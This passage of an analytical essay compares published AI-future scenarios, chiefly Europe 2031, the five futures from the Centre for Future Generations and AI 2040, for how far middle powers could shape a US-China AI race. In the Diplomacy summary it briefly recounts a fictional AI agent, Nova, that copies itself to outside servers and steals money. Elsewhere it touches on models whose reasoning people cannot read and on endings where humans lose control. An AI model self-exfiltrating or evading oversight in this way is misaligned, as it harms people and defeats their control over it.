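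Middle powers could have provided inspectors to verify a pause. Katzke and Futerman point out that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to confirm a rival's compliance also expose its secrets. Inspectors from India or Switzerland could tell each side whether the other had stopped and reveal little else. They would need a draft agreement, trained staff and Chinese consent, which governments could not arrange in the few weeks after the leak. If governments had started a year earlier, the summits could have offered the committee a pause that both sides could verify.

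## Scenarios with more than two players

The governments at the summits in *AI 2027* act too late to matter. In other scenarios, third countries make larger decisions earlier, though few of these decisions would change the course of the race.

### *Europe 2031*

The most detailed example is *Europe 2031*, which appeared in June 2026. Daan Juijn and Stan van Baarsen wrote it with Judith Dada, Lily Stelling, Philip Fox, Alex Petropoulos and Michiel Bakker, and the journalist Tom Chivers edited the text. The Dutch edition of August 2026 lists an eighth author, Maximilian Negele. According to *Europe 2031*, the group includes people who have advised governments, built frontier models and invested in European AI companies. They don't present the story as a prediction.

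The story follows Caroline Dubois, a trade official at the European Commission, and her friend Christian Vogt, a German founder in San Francisco. It retells real events up to June 2026 and is fictional after that, with the invented companies Atlas (American), Helios (European) and Zimo (Chinese).

Europe makes its most important decision early in the scenario. In August 2026 the French and German leaders realize how dependent Europe has become. Their technical advisers want to remove nearly all the rules that slow down data-center construction, but their political advisers warn that voters would punish them for it. The leaders choose a more popular program, which requires critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. The program backfires in 2027, when Zimo publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. The public bodies that had switched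 to European suppliers have weaker defenses, and criminals hold their systems to ransom.

In the scenario, Washington demands in 2028 that ASML stop selling and servicing its older lithography machines in China. The Dutch government refuses and asks Japan and South Korea for support, but both depend on American troops and decline. When Washington threatens to use the foreign direct product rule, the Dutch give in and get nothing in return. The real dispute came sooner, when the Dutch rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026. The prediction was only partly foresight, because members of Congress had introduced the bill two months before the scenario appeared.

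A shortage of compute leads to the next confrontation. In April 2029 the United States sorts countries into three tiers and limits the roughly 100 countries in the middle tier to a combined 25% of any American provider's frontier capacity. European customers alone already use nearly that much, so their allocation falls by about half. Washington puts the Netherlands in the top tier and most of the EU in the middle one, which looks like an easy way to separate the country that has the chokepoint from its neighbors. When EU governments later vote on retaliation, the Netherlands is among those opposed, and the proposal fails.

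In March 2031 the White House demands a controlling vote over ASML's output, customers and technology. It offers new factories on American soil and small cash payments to every European, and threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI if the EU refuses. China threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch accept. The story stops before the Europeans decide. In the epilogue, set in 2034, Caroline is in New Mexico, looking back on the collapse.

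Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe is weak because the United States can do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI. Their numbers support this. ASML makes 85 EUV machines a year in 2028, and the world should have about 700 by 2031, so a year-long embargo would leave chipmakers with only about an eighth fewer machines. The harshest retaliation EU governments consider in 2029 would have done even less, because it would have withheld machines only from factories in Arizona, while Taiwan still makes most of the best chips.

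Europe makes many decisions in this scenario, but nearly all of them affect only Europe. The Dutch surrender in 2028, although it carries out Washington's decision, comes closest to affecting the race because it deprives China of some chipmaking capacity.

### Would more compute have saved Europe?

In the epilogue, Caroline says that in 2026 Europe should have created special zones where a data center could get its permits in three months instead of two years, reused the grid connections of closed power plants, and invited American cloud companies to build there under European law. She thinks this could have raised Europe's share of the world's compute from 5% to 15% or even 20% within five years. The threat of losing access to so much compute would then have stopped Washington from rationing AI.

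In Europe 2031's compute forecast, the lower target of 15% would give Europe about 56 gigawatts in 2031 instead of 21. The extra 35 gigawatts exceed the 30 that the whole world had at the start of 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $1.75 trillion, most of which would presumably come from American companies. The United States would lose nine percentage points, China would lose 1.5, and other countries would lose a little, partly because chips that would have gone to the UAE and Saudi Arabia would go to Europe instead. These losses add up to slightly more than Europe's gain, so the figures are approximate. Middle powers would also be competing with each other for the same chips, which would complicate efforts to form a coalition among them.

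The forecast doesn't estimate how much a threat to this compute would deter Washington. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that American developers use all the compute hosted in Europe. With six months of research left, switching off 15% of the world's compute would delay them by about six weeks. With three years left, the delay would be nine months. The policy could give Europe real leverage in a slow race.

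The extra capacity would probably come too late for the crisis in the story, though. Europe 2031 expects most of it to open in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026, but Washington starts rationing in April 2029. Seeing the data centers go up might have led American officials to hold back, or to act sooner. Servers in France also wouldn't help French users if Washington ordered the developer to shut out foreigners, as it did in June 2026.

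Caroline also regrets that Europe never formed a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In its recommendations, Europe 2031 suggests that such a group could demand safer models and mediate between the United States and China, and that mediation might be its most important role. This is the scenario's strongest claim that third countries could change how the race ends. It is also the least developed, because the coalition exists only as something Caroline wishes had happened.

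### Britain and the EU in the five futures

Juijn had already helped to write a broader set of scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures with two endings each. The five futures differ in how quickly AI improves and how many developers control it (Centre for Future Generations, *The future of AI*).

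In Plateau, AI improves slowly and never becomes general. American investment dries up while European governments spend more, and by the end of 2025 one European company has almost caught up with the American and Chinese leaders. European governments also decide not to restrict open models, because their public services depend on them. In one ending this does no harm, and cheap AI spreads widely. In the other, an American company releases a much more capable open model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The ending depends on whether a huge training run at another American company succeeds, so Europe's decision does harm only if something happens elsewhere to make it dangerous.

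In Big AI, the most important players besides the US and Chinese governments are three American companies rather than other countries. Together, the companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. In one ending, AI agents do about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. In the other, the EU tries to strengthen its data-protection rules but weakens them after the companies threaten to leave. The companies then use the same threat against American states.

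Third countries do much more in Diplomacy. Britain and Canada hold a summit on AI security in September 2026. Chinese researchers attend, although their government has no formal invitation, and help set up a group that works on ways to verify future treaties. In late 2027 an American AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000. The frightened governments then agree to fund safety research together through a new institute in London, and the EU reserves 35% of its gigafactories' compute for it. In 2029, however, the United States and China make the most important deal by themselves. Both countries will keep developing more capable models, but neither will let its companies release them.

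In the better ending, an American company finds a way to detect when an AI is deceptive. European academics and national safety institutes help turn this into a reliable method for controlling AI within six months. The EU, the United States, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty that licenses developers. Members decide by supermajority each year whether to allow more capable models, and they share the proceeds of a 25% tax on AI according to population and need. Third countries therefore get a vote on how fast AI advances, which no country gets in *AI 2027*.

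The worse ending begins with the same deal between the superpowers. Because developers can't release their best models, researchers outside the United States can test their ideas only on older ones, and safety research falls behind. A two-country agreement could plausibly do harm this way, by excluding everyone else. But Özcan and colleagues don't estimate how much foreign researchers would have contributed. The models in this ending have also stopped reasoning in text that people can read, so the researchers might have failed even with access to the best models.

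Some of the European contributions already look too optimistic. The EU's gigafactories begin to open in early 2026 in Big AI and are nearly complete in early 2028 in Diplomacy, but by December 2026 the EU had not selected any sites. Juijn seems to have become more pessimistic, since the gigafactories in *Europe 2031* don't open until 2030.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the *AI 2027* team, gives other countries a larger part than *AI 2027* did. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's last ten years or so as a time to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep every step reversible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes how the two governments trace AI chips and move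 them to sites that both can inspect.

Third countries benefit from the delay but don't cause it. They catch up because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as having companies in several countries scale up slowly and safely. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, many of them get close to the frontier, which is meant to stop a few executives or officials from having superintelligence to themselves for a time. The careful ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, leaves the United States in control of the world.

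The plan still needs their consent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan aims to account for about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China would cover only about 82% if they declared every chip on their own territory, so countries hosting another 17% would have to cooperate. Washington could order American companies to declare the compute they own abroad, but it would still need the host countries' permission to send inspectors, and perhaps half of the compute in third countries has other owners.

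Leaving these countries out would make the deal unsafe. *Europe 2031* forecasts that they will have about 59 gigawatts of compute in 2031, more than sixty times the size of Colossus 2. A secret project could use part of that to overtake laboratories that had agreed to slow down.

Friedman complains that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem. The 99% target supports his objection. A defender could reply that few governments would refuse a request from both superpowers. This is a good reply, because a swing state loses most of its bargaining power when the two sides agree.

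It is also unclear what influence other countries would have after joining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the plan covers monitoring and mutual threats in detail but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. Before opening its data centers to inspectors, the South Korean or Emirati government would want to know whether it had a vote. Özcan and colleagues do include a voting rule in their treaty.

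The larger role for third countries is only weak evidence that the team has changed its mind about their power. The AI Futures Project says Plan A is what it thinks should happen, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. A verified slowdown requires the consent of countries that host compute, while a forecast of a race can assume they aren't consulted. The Plan A scenario also includes rival plans. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes one in which the United States leads a coalition against China, and the allies' role would again be to strengthen the American side.

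### More players or more time?

| Scenario | Who makes the important decisions | Largest act by a third country | Timing of AGI | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | United States and China | October summits, without effect | 2027 | Extinction in 2030, or a world government under American control |
| Plateau | American companies; European governments | Europe leaves open models unrestricted | Never reached | Cheap, useful AI, or a wave of cyberattacks |
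| Big AI | Three American companies | EU gives up its data-protection rules | No date; agents still need supervision | Rapid automation, or companies that governments can't control |
| Diplomacy | United States and China, with Britain and the EU | Summits, verification work and compute for safety research | No date; superhuman coders from 2029 | A licensing treaty, or an unstable pause |
| *Europe 2031* | United States and China; EU governments | Dutch stop ASML's exports to China under pressure | No date; superintelligence still ahead in March 2031 | Europe must choose a side |
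| *AI 2040* | United States and China | Joining the inspection system | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Slow, supervised progress in several countries |

The scenarios with more players also have slower AI progress, so the table alone can't show which of these differences gives third countries more to do. One way to separate their effects is to vary only one at a time.

Adding the EU from *Europe 2031* to *AI 2027* would change almost nothing if *AI 2027* kept its pace. In *Europe 2031*, the EU takes four months to decide whether the American rationing counts as coercion. If it started a similar inquiry on the day of the October leak in *AI 2027*, it would finish in February 2028, two months after humans probably lose their last chance to keep control in the race ending.

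In *Europe 2031*, AI makes algorithmic progress a little over twice as fast in November 2028. In *AI 2027*, it is already fifty times as fast by September 2027. If *AI 2027* kept the same players but ran at the slower pace, China's three-to-six-month lag would represent roughly six months to a year of ordinary progress instead of more than a decade. The race could go on for years, long enough for a halt in deliveries of lithography machines to reduce the supply of chips. The Netherlands would therefore have more leverage, even without a role in the scenario.

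Third countries' options in these scenarios therefore come mostly from the extra time. Adding players mainly changes which of those options they use, and this can make them look weaker. In *Europe 2031*, Europe could decide to use ASML as a threat if it were a single player, but its governments have different fears and can't agree to do so.

*AI 2040* allows the clearest comparison because the same team gives dates for superintelligence with and without the deal. The dates are ten years apart because of a decision by the United States and China. Slower progress gives other countries time to catch up without needing any new powers.

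### The cost of a larger cast

Every additional player makes a scenario harder to write and to check. If two governments each choose between two options at three points, there are 64 possible sequences of choices, and with five governments there are 32,768. *Europe 2031* deals with this by following a single path and discussing one alternative at the end. Özcan and colleagues cover ten endings, but have to describe whole years in a few paragraphs.

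More detail also creates more chances for error, as the failed vote in *Europe 2031* shows. Under EU rules, a qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. In the story, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states oppose retaliation, and Italy abstains. These seven have about 28% of the population, so if every other country had voted in favor, the proposal would have passed with 20 countries and 72% of the population. Another large country such as Spain must have held back, but the story doesn't mention one. This matters because the vote is the closest Europe comes to using its power against the United States.

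Authors may also tend to give their own region the interesting choices. In *AI 2027*, a committee of American officials and executives makes the crucial decision. A think tank in Brussels imagined the London institute and the European compute for safety research. *Europe 2031* openly argues for a stronger Europe, which it says would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Its team took no money from the AI industry, and the European governments in its scenario fail at almost everything they try. But a story meant to push Europe to act has to show that Europe had a chance and wasted it, so the team had a reason to overstate what different policies could have achieved.

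The same focus leaves other countries out. Like *AI 2027*, *Europe 2031* never shows Taiwan or a Gulf government making a decision that affects the race. Tabletop exercises like those behind *AI 2027* could help correct this, because a player representing Taiwan or the UAE would have a reason to look for moves that writers in California or Brussels had missed.
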